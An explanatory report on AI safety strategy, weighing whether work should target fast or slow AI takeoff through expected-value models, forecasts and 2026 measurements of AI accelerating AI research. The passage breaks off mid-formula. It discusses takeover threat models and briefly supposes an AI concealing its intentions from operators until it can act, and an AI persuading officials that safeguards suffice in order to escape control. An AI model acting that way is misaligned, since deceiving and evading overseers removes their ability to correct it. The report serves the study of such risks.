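# Whether AI safety effort should prioritize fast-takeoff or slow-takeoff worlds

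## What takeoff speed means and what has to be decided

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. AI takeoff is the transition from roughly that level to AI far beyond human ability. Estimates of how long it would take range from days to decades. People working on AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI from doing severe harm, disagree about which speed to prepare for.

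The main harm at issue is AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans. Takeoff speed affects this risk because it determines how much time people have, once very capable systems exist, to notice a fault and respond. A ten-year takeoff would leave time for several generations of systems, public debate and new laws, while a two-week takeoff would leave time for little beyond what people had prepared in advance. Work that helps in one case may be useless in the other, so a funder with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on each.

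The main reason to expect a takeoff at all is a feedback loop. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* starts from coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and supposes that they do 1 percent of the work of making a new AI system. A better assistant might do 2 percent, or 5, or 50. AGI could by definition do all of it, faster than people can and in millions of copies. If AI does the research that improves AI, and progress accelerates as a result, that is called an intelligence explosion. The idea has long since spread beyond the small circle that first debated it. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports a warning from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, and from scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion.

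There is no agreed marker for the start or end of a takeoff. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) sets the human level at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, plans for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Measuring from the second, higher bar makes the takeoff start later, so the same events count as a shorter takeoff. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to any human yardstick, arguing that human cognition is not itself general.

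The end of takeoff is no clearer. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), Musk declared in November 2026 that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) had arrived, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions. Someone who accepts Musk's claim would think takeoff is over, while LeCun's reply leaves open whether it has begun.

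### How soon, how long and how smoothly

Three questions about the future of AI are easy to confuse, but answering one settles very little about the other two.

Timelines are about how long it will be until AGI or fully automated AI research arrives. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, distinguishes timelines, which are about when transformative AI might arrive, from takeoff speed, which is about what happens after that. For example, Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent. That is a claim about timelines, and it is compatible with expecting a takeoff of a week or of twenty years. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* addresses a separate debate about which timelines to prioritize, and its conclusions do not automatically apply to takeoff speed. A person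 may have good reason to work as though AGI were three years off and still not know whether to plan for a fast takeoff or a gradual one.

Takeoff speed, the second question, is a matter of duration: how long the passage lasts once it starts.

The remaining question is whether progress comes in jumps. Discontinuous progress is a sudden jump in ability between one system and the next, and progress can be fast without any such jump. Shah and his co-authors find it plausible that automated research will set off a runaway feedback loop, which would leave very little calendar time to react. They also assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability will not leap far ahead as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. This assumption does not limit how fast progress happens in calendar time. If a new system appeared every three days, each slightly better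 than the one before, the whole takeoff could finish within a few months and still be continuous.

If progress is smooth, researchers can test a safety method on current systems and learn something about the next ones, which a sudden jump would prevent. But smooth progress can still be too fast to leave time for running the tests and understanding the results. Shah and colleagues conclude that AI may therefore have to do more of the safety work itself.

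It also matters which quantity is supposed to be smooth. In a 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the opposite side of the question, Eliezer Yudkowsky granted that any process is continuous at some level. The first nuclear pile, for example, was almost critical an hour before it went critical. His example from AI is a system that can hide 95 percent of what its actions mean from its operators. It has reason to lie low until it can hide everything, and then it has reason to act, so a small gain in ability produces a large change in behavior. The example is hypothetical, but it shows why smooth progress on a test of ability does not guarantee that events will be gradual.

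Duration and smoothness can even have opposite relationships to how soon advanced AI arrives. Ajeya Cotra, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, thinks a slower takeoff would probably come with a longer wait for the first milestone. Raemon, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, weakly expects a smoother takeoff to bring powerful AI sooner, because people in a smooth world use AI for AI research all along, while those in a world with a late jump do so only near the end. The two claims are compatible because Cotra is talking about duration and Raemon about smoothness.

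### Measuring by the clock and by the economy

The older way to measure takeoff speed is to count the time from near-human to far-superhuman AI. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use this definition, and offer an alternative end point, when AI does almost all economically productive work. They call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses three categories: fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). A three-month takeoff is therefore fast for Cotton-Barratt and Ord but moderate for Bostrom.

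*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, by Tom Davidson, measures takeoff from an earlier point. It counts the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. An advantage of this measure is that it starts well below AGI, so people might see takeoff under way while they could still act on it.

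The other usual measure is economic. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed it in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an essay that set the terms of most later debate. He argues that someone will work out how to build a slightly worse version of AGI before anyone builds AGI itself, and that the slightly worse version would already transform the world. If so, growth should rise through intermediate rates. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He adds a parallel version with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

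At 3 percent annual growth, world output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, sustained throughout, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. The test is therefore whether the world spends several years growing at rates unprecedented in the modern economy before output doubles in a single year. It divides futures into two categories but does not specify how long the takeoff lasts in either.

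Anyone can check the test against published statistics, but output may not track what matters. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, has made this objection in the most detail. He argues that planners should care about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Growth and the point of no return both result from AI ability, but they may need different abilities and follow them after different delays. AI has to be cheap enough to replace workers in many jobs before it can speed up the whole world economy, and firms have to design products, build factories and get past regulators. But one very capable system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to gain decisive political influence. An AI that wanted to escape control might only have to persuade officials that existing safeguards were adequate.

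Kokotajlo draws a historical parallel with European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output was still roughly on its ancient trend and growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Anyone watching output for signs of a shift in power would have noticed it about 150 years late.

He also describes how the test could give the wrong answer in each direction. In one case, useful AI spreads through the economy only after years of delay. Everyone can see it coming and smaller failures give ample warning, yet recorded growth jumps from 3 percent to 300 percent without pausing at 30, so the test returns "fast". In the other, a government pours computing power into a single human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system soon neutralizes its opponents, but it is too expensive to change the economy quickly,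 so output later goes through its four-year doubling and the test returns "slow".

Others have similar doubts for different reasons. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part starts very small, it can grow steadily for years and barely affect the total until it is about to overtake the rest. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky forecast that growth would stay near 5 percent a year until AI killed everyone. If so, no economic statistic would show a takeoff in time to be useful.

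These objections show that output can fail to track danger, but not how often it does, and Kokotajlo himself expects a correlation, though not a very strong one. He would instead define a slower takeoff by the conditions leading up to the point of no return: whether smaller failures have given warning, whether AI systems differ from one another, whether many people are alarmed, whether progress is spread over many projects, and how strange the world has become. This definition is closer to what a planner cares about, but he concedes that it has no precise threshold. The output test is best kept as one rough indicator of a takeoff's effect on the world. Duration more directly measures how much time people will have to respond, although its end points are vague.

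### Fast, intermediate and slow

Here, a fast takeoff lasts days to months, an intermediate takeoff about one to five years, and a slow takeoff more than about five years. These boundaries are conventional, and a real takeoff could fall on one of them, but they separate situations that call for different plans. Most laws, research programs and hiring rounds cannot start and finish within days or months. One to five years is enough time for a crash program. With more than five years, ordinary institutions have some chance to catch up.

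Many authors use "slow" for takeoffs in the middle band. Christiano's slow takeoff can fit almost entirely inside it, with a four-year doubling and then an explosion. Cotra's "slow" view still has the world going from automated science to something unrecognizable within a matter of years. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count anything from years upward as slow. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in Reducing Suffering's collection of predictions, called a takeoff of a few years "semi-hard", which puts it nearer the fast end. Raemon reports having long taken "slow takeoff" to mean one that arrives late, and fears that policymakers will make the same mistake. An argument that safety work should concentrate on slow takeoff is therefore often about a period of two or three years, and reading it as a claim about decades would seem to make it recommend more patience than its author intended.

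### From a forecast to a choice

For a long time the debate was about which takeoff speed to expect. In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over whether a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it outran the rest of the world. The philosopher David Chalmers analyzed the idea in 2010, and Muehlhauser (2012) defended a modest version of it, which requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on takeoff speed in Bostrom's book, states his argument as an equation: the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power (the effort going into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it). Bostrom expected effort to rise steeply once AI supplied most of it and difficulty to stay level or fall, so he concluded that a fast or moderate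 takeoff looked likely. The guide calls the argument unconvincing. In 2014 Cotton-Barratt and Ord pointed out that people had discussed which speed was more likely far more than which was more desirable and what followed from that. Their short essay was the first explicit treatment of priorities.

Deciding which takeoff scenario to prepare for is separate from deciding which to try to bring about, though the two are easy to confuse. People can prepare for a fast takeoff while trying to make it less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that direct technical work might reasonably assume a fast takeoff, but that strategy should not, because strategic choices can change how likely a fast takeoff is.

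Current work includes both preparing for rapid change and trying to alter its speed. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats rapid change as something that may well happen and considers what to settle beforehand, such as norms and laws on the rights of digital beings, since human institutions would have no time for long deliberation once it began. On altering the speed, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* describes *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with proposals for legislation. It also describes OpenAI's suggestion that a measure of how well its base models predict text could help the industry track and pace its progress.

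How much each decision matters depends on who is making it. A government or a leading AI company has some influence over takeoff speed. A research group of six people has very little, so it mostly has to decide what to prepare for, unless its results would also help others build more capable AI.

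## How to compare scenarios by probability and leverage

A group deciding which takeoff to prepare for needs two estimates for each scenario: how likely it is, and how much good the group's work would do if it happened. The second estimate is the work's leverage, meaning how much one more unit of work improves the outcome if that scenario is the real one. A unit can be a researcher's year or a million dollars, as long as it is the same throughout. Multiplying the two estimates and adding up the results over all scenarios gives the expected value of the work:

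value of a unit of work = sum over scenarios of (probability of the scenario × leverage in that scenario)

Summing across scenarios matters because work aimed at one often helps in another. The formula treats the probabilities as fixed, so it leaves out any effect the work has on takeoff speed.

People often consider only probability or only leverage. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord attributes some of the disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive to this habit. Some people talk about early dates because an early arrival would matter so much, while others talk about later dates because those are more likely, and both can be right about the same forecast. Planning only for the most likely case is also a mistake. Ord cites a forecast by Kokotajlo that implies a 28 percent chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35 percent during the next and 37 percent after that.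 The next term is the most likely single term, but a plan that works only if transformative AI arrives then has a 65 percent chance of failing.

### The most dangerous scenario and the best target

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose fast takeoff has a 20 percent probability and a 60 percent risk of catastrophe, while slower takeoff has an 80 percent probability and a 10 percent risk. Suppose also that a team has to specialize in one scenario. A year of its work would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points if it prepared for a fast takeoff and one occurred, or by 0.2 points if it prepared for a slower takeoff and one occurred.

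| | Fast takeoff | Slower takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 80% |
| Risk of catastrophe in that scenario | 60% | 10% |
| Contribution to total risk | 12 points | 8 points |
| Risk reduction from a year of work, in that scenario | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| Expected risk reduction | 0.10 points | 0.16 points |

The team does more good by preparing for a slower takeoff, because it is four times as likely as a fast one. This holds even though fast takeoff accounts for 60 percent of the total risk of 20 percent, and the team's work would achieve more than twice as much in a fast takeoff. For fast takeoff to be an equally good choice, the team's work on it would have to be four times as effective as its work on slower takeoff, which means reducing the risk in a fast takeoff by 0.8 percentage points. In general, the two options are equal when the ratio of their leverage is the inverse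 of the ratio of their probabilities.

A scenario's share of the risk is the amount of harm there is to prevent, and leverage is the amount that one more unit of work would prevent. The share of risk is a reliable guide only if a unit of work removes the same proportion of the risk in every scenario. In the example, the team removes 2 percent of the risk in a slower takeoff (0.2 points of 10) but only about 0.8 percent in a fast one (0.5 points of 60). Anyone who argues that most of the work should go to fast takeoff because most of the risk is there must therefore defend the assumption that these proportions are about equal.

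A project that helps in both scenarios may be better than one that specializes. If it cut risk by 0.3 points in a fast takeoff and 0.15 in a slower one, it would be second best in each, but its expected reduction would be 0.18 points, more than that of either specialized project.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, reaches a similar conclusion about scenarios that differ in how much institutional support safety work has. He puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A, which has the most support, and at 75 percent under Plan E, where almost nobody is making a dedicated effort. Yet he recommends aiming most work at Plans C and D. Under Plan D, a small team inside an AI company has a little computing power to spend on safety, so it could use better techniques. Under Plan E, he thinks the main task is to build political will.

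### What leverage is made of

Leverage depends on three factors. The stakes are how much better the future would be if people averted the catastrophe. Tractability is how much added work helps to solve the problem. The third factor is how much work other people will do, which matters because they tend to take the best opportunities first. The charity evaluator GiveWell and the career advice organization 80,000 Hours compare causes with a similar three-factor model. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) derives a similar formula from a mathematical model of research, which defines tractability more exactly.

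Leverage depends partly on the stakes, meaning how valuable the future would be if an AI takeover were averted. Avoiding takeover does not guarantee a good future, because a few people might still seize power, a war or an engineered pandemic might follow, or society might commit itself too early to bad values. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares the stakes in a world where fully automated AI research arrives by 2027 with those in a world where it arrives by 2035. For each world, two researchers estimated the chances of avoiding such failures and multiplied them together. One found the future 29 percent more valuable in the 2035 case, and the other found it 54 percent more valuable. On their figures, work aimed at 2027 has to reduce takeover risk by 29 to 54 percent more than work aimed at 2035 to have equal leverage.

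Those figures concern timelines, but the same kind of correction applies to takeoff speed. If averting catastrophe were worth 1.3 times as much in a slower takeoff, the break-even in the invented example would rise from 0.8 points to 1.04. The philosophy paper *High risk, low reward* argues more generally that, across a range of assumptions, a high level of existential risk lowers the value of reducing it, because surviving one catastrophe secures less of the future if others are likely to follow.

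### Why extra work counts for more where there is little of it

The usual argument for prioritizing fast-takeoff worlds is that less safety work will have been done in them by the time it is needed, so each additional piece of work counts for more. How much more depends on how quickly the returns to safety work diminish.

Cotton-Barratt starts from a problem with a fixed but unknown difficulty, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. Any amount of work below that difficulty leaves the problem unsolved, and that amount or more solves it. For problems like these, nobody knows the difficulty even to the nearest power of ten. His rough test is that no tenfold range, say from 100 to 1,000 units of work, should hold more than 30 percent of the probability. He then makes a simplifying assumption, that the probability is level on a logarithmic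 scale between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y. The chance that a total of z units is enough is then

chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

If the chance of success grows with the logarithm of total work, z, then every doubling of z adds the same amount to that chance. One more unit of work adds the slope of the curve, 1 / (z × ln(y/x)), where ln(y/x) is a constant that reflects how wide the uncertainty is. The constant changes once people learn that the work so far has failed, but the gain from an extra unit is still divided by z.

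In a second invented example, the difficulty lies somewhere between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years. By the time a solution is needed, the field will have put in 100 researcher-years if takeoff is fast and 1,000 if it is slower. The chance of success is 25 percent in the fast case and 50 percent in the slower one. One more researcher-year adds about 0.11 percentage points in the fast case and 0.011 in the slower one. If the probabilities of fast and slower takeoff are 20 and 80 percent, as before, the expected gain is about 0.022 points for fast takeoff and 0.009 for slower takeoff, so fast takeoff is now the better target by a factor of 2.5.

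Under logarithmic returns, a scenario that is a quarter as likely as another is still the better target if it will receive less than a quarter as much work, provided the stakes and difficulty are equal. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use this reasoning to recommend focusing present safety research on fast takeoff.

The total in the formula is all the work anyone will do before the deadline, including work not yet started. A team that solves an easy part of the problem today has often done what another team would have done next year. Cotton-Barratt stresses that the benefit of extra work is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it.

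When the total amount of work is uncertain, a planner should average one divided by the total rather than divide one by the average total. Suppose a fast takeoff is equally likely to see 50 researcher-years of work or 1,000. One divided by the average, 525, is 0.0019. The average of 1/50 and 1/1,000 is 0.0105, more than five times as much. A real chance that almost nobody will be working on the problem therefore makes extra work much more valuable.

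### How far to trust logarithmic returns

The formula above applies to a single problem of unknown difficulty. AI safety is more like a field of many problems, and Cotton-Barratt argues that such a field should also show roughly logarithmic returns. He assumes that the problems' difficulties range over several powers of ten, that harder problems are no more valuable than easy ones, and that no single discovery outweighs the rest. In one of his simulations, researchers work on 100 equally valuable problems at once, each 5 percent harder than the one before. When total effort rises from 200 units to 1,000, the rate of return falls to about a quarter of its earlier level, compared with a fifth if returns were exactly logarithmic.

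Some historical evidence supports logarithmic returns. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources going into science grow exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. Cotton-Barratt finds the same pattern in new drug approvals in the United States, though he grants that using up the easy discoveries may not fully explain it. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found a logarithmic relationship between the number of leading contributors and the total number of contributors in mature fields, but a square-root relationship in young ones.

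That exception could matter here, since AI safety is a young field. If benefits grow with the square root of total work, ten times as much work makes an extra unit about 3.2 times less valuable, compared with ten times less under logarithmic returns. In the second invented example, fast takeoff would then fall from 2.5 times the value of slower takeoff to about 0.8 times, reversing the recommendation. Wagner-Döbler's finding is weak evidence for this, because the number of leading contributors may be a poor measure of progress. But a planner who relies on scarcity of work to justify a focus on fast takeoff should check whether the conclusion still holds if returns diminish more slowly.

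The approximation can also fail when total effort is small. Some problems require a large amount of predictable work. If that work takes 1,000 researcher-years and a fast takeoff allows only 100, another researcher-year adds almost nothing to the chance of success, however few people are working. Early work also adds little if the success curve is S-shaped.

### Early and late AI as a worked case

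*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) comes closest to a full calculation with real estimates, though it concerns timelines rather than takeoff speed. It compares safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with work for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years out. Its first model multiplies three ratios: how likely early AI is compared with late AI, how relevant present work is to each, and how much total work the late problem will receive compared with the early one.

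The relevance ratio reflects what Toby Ord, in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, calls nearsightedness. People who work on a distant threat may choose the wrong risk or the wrong approach, and later researchers will have better information and tools. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done decades ahead is worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He thinks it equally plausible that recruiting people or correcting the field's direction is worth ten times as much early on as it would be later. These are informal judgments in an argument Ord presents as qualitative.

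Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their estimates. The medians were 0.22 for relative likelihood, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work. Their product is 3.3, so by these estimates an extra unit of work on early AI would be about three times as valuable as one on later AI, even though early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

That model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes the opposite extreme, that each field grows exponentially in proportion to the work it already contains, so a 1 percent addition today is still a 1 percent addition at the deadline. Under logarithmic returns, a 1 percent addition is worth the same whatever the total, so late AI's larger total no longer lowers the value of work on it. The value of additional work depends instead on how much each problem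 has received so far. The median estimate was that late AI had received three times as much as early AI, and 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, which makes work on late AI about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models.

The factor of 10 for total work should not be applied to takeoff speed, because it depends on the decades of extra research that precede late AI. A fast and a slow takeoff can begin on the same day, after the same research. In that case, any difference in total work has to come from what people do during the takeoff.

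### Evidence and judgment

The rate at which returns diminish has more data behind it than any other input, though the data come from other fields. Researchers can count how many people work on AI safety now, but they can only forecast how many would join during a takeoff. Experiments can show whether a safety method works on present systems, but they can't measure how many percentage points a year of research takes off the probability of catastrophe, so that figure is a judgment even when good experiments inform it.

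Estimates of the stakes rest almost entirely on judgment. Two researchers at Forethought call several of their own inputs "illegible guesses" and say that repeating the exercise on another day could easily have reversed their ranking of early and later arrival. Probability estimates are based on arguments and indirect evidence, since nobody has observed a takeoff.

The estimates that Cotton-Barratt collected ranged from 1.4 to 30 for total work, from 0.5 to 3 for relevance, and from 0.17 to 1.7 for relative likelihood. Multiplying the lowest estimates makes work on early AI about an eighth as valuable as work on late AI, and multiplying the highest makes it about 150 times as valuable. Probably no single respondent gave either combination, but Cotton-Barratt notes that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion.

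The break-even ratio is useful because a planner who cannot say how much a year of work would achieve in either scenario may still be able to say whether it would achieve four times as much in one as in the other. Cotton-Barratt's main conclusion from his models is that neither scenario is a better target by several orders of magnitude. An unusually good project aimed at the less favored scenario can therefore be worth more than an ordinary project aimed at the other.

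## Estimating how likely each takeoff speed is

Nobody has observed a takeoff, so probabilities for the three bands have to come from models of what would drive one and measurements of whether one has started. Both mainly concern the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. A takeoff could be over within months if each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner, but it could take many years if each improvement helps less than the last.

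### The research feedback loop

Better AI speeds up AI research, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more research than the one before. Progress accelerates only if each gain speeds up research by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of the next.

Economists measure the returns to research with a number, r. Each time the total research done so far doubles, the quality of AI software doubles r times. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling software quality doubles the rate of research. If r is 2, each doubling of quality takes about 1.4 times as much research as the last, but the research goes twice as fast. If one doubling takes 12 months, the next takes about 8.5 and the one after that 6. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the last, and the intervals lengthen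 from 12 months to 24 and then 48. Progress therefore accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. Davidson, quoted in *the ai explosion might never happen*, calls the first case a "software singularity" and the second a "software fizzle". He adds that even in a singularity, returns would worsen before software became infinitely good.

In most industries, better technology does not speed up research enough to sustain acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. AI could be different because it can do research itself.

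Progress can also speed up without the self-improvement loop sustaining itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one used for epidemics. Above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they die away. In the paper's simplest model, higher research productivity speeds up progress without changing that number. So a company that has doubled its pace may continue at that pace without accelerating further.

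### Computing power and experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips and time. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other training. A million AI systems doing research on the same chips would have to wait a long time to test their ideas. It is unknown to what extent better thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labor and computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

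Some algorithms may also pay off only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithmic progress in the main phase of training ran at 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. If that difference is inherent to the algorithms, automated researchers would stall once the supply of chips stopped growing. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. Automated researchers with a fixed supply might look for and find other methods.

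AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the process. Suppose training has two stages that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so a hundredfold improvement in one stage yields about a twofold gain overall. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress surges and then stalls until the other stage catches up.

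These limits could make a fast takeoff intermediate or slow, though none of them clearly will. Two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, co-wrote the same paper. In a note about it, they write that the evidence for any single bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

### Davidson's forecast and Forethought's

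Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model was the first detailed attempt to estimate the length of takeoff from these considerations. It measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Its most important input is the gap in effective compute between training AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and training AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that the second takes 10,000 times as much. He expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year as AI crossed this gap, which would take almost six years, and perhaps a hundredfold, which would take two.

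The figure of 10,000 was a compromise between two lines of evidence. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and Davidson estimated that tripling a model's size would take only about ten times as much training compute, which suggests a narrow gap. But machines have often taken over a large share of human work without coming close to doing the rest. More than 80 percent of the cognitive work people did in 1700 may now be automated, mostly on farms, by methods that don't help automate the rest.

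He gave these probabilities, all on the condition that AGI arrives by 2100:

| What Davidson timed | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in the economy | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| The same, if AGI needs far less training compute than he assumed | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| From 20% to 100% of AI research tasks | 10% | 30% | 70% |

Davidson also put about 40 percent on the whole-economy transition taking more than five years, so in the three bands used here, his main forecast is roughly 25 percent fast, 35 percent intermediate and 40 percent slow. But he starts measuring well before human-level AI. For the transition from AGI to superintelligence, which is closer to what takeoff means here, his best guess was less than a year unless people chose to go slower. His model therefore gives an intermediate or a fast takeoff depending on the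 starting point, so a planner has to choose a starting point before using anyone's figures.

Some of the inputs are out of date. Davidson's median scenario put the surge in automated research around 2040. In his model, a much earlier surge would most likely mean that AGI needs less training compute than he assumed, which would make takeoff faster. The second row of the table is therefore a better starting point for anyone who now expects AGI within a few years.

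In 2025 the research group Forethought, where Davidson now works, published *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* The paper examines whether, once AI has fully automated AI research, better software alone could keep progress accelerating with no increase in chips. If it could, very dangerous abilities might appear before the world was ready, even if progress stayed continuous. In a follow-up, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated a roughly 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a roughly 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

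Forethought distinguishes three kinds of intelligence explosion by what AI can improve. In a software explosion, AI improves only software, such as algorithms and training data. In an AI-technology explosion it also designs better chips, and in a full-stack explosion it also builds the factories that make them. Software is the quickest to change, since a company can copy new code to every machine it owns in a day, while a chip factory takes years to build. A software explosion therefore makes a fast takeoff more likely. If software improvements stall and progress has to wait for new chips or factories, an intermediate or slow takeoff is more likely, though AI might eventually speed up construction as well.

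### Measurements of AI doing AI research

By 2026 researchers could check parts of the loop against data from inside AI companies, mostly from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short snippets out of chatbots in 2023 to giving whole files to coding agents by 2026. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

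The automated share of research work rose from 1 to 26 percent in six months, which is a striking increase. But even if that 26 percent took no time and the rest of the work went on as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. By the same reasoning, a tenfold speed-up would require automating 90 percent of the work, so the last tasks to be automated matter a great deal.

Measures of output and surveys of staff are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, found that the company's staff survey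 gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less definite in the confidential version. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under 2x, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a speed-up above 2x plausible.

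METR then spent eleven weeks inside the company. It concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the details. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but calls this a very uncertain guess. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

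The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI ability into one score. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models lowered the figure to 1.4. The index also favors tasks that are easy to check, and the years before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

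Outsiders cannot verify much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing it could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. Anthropic staff have made much stronger claims than METR. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers those ratings very weak evidence because people answered quickly in informal polls and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

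The acceleration is still the best direct evidence that the loop has begun to matter. It surprised people who follow the subject closely. Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026) that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

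Doubling the pace of progress does not by itself amount to a fast takeoff. Ten years of progress at the old rate would still take five years, and fitting it into one year would require a tenfold increase in the rate.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the loop would have to be to keep accelerating with no growth in chips, staff or other outside inputs. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

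return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI ability from better algorithms

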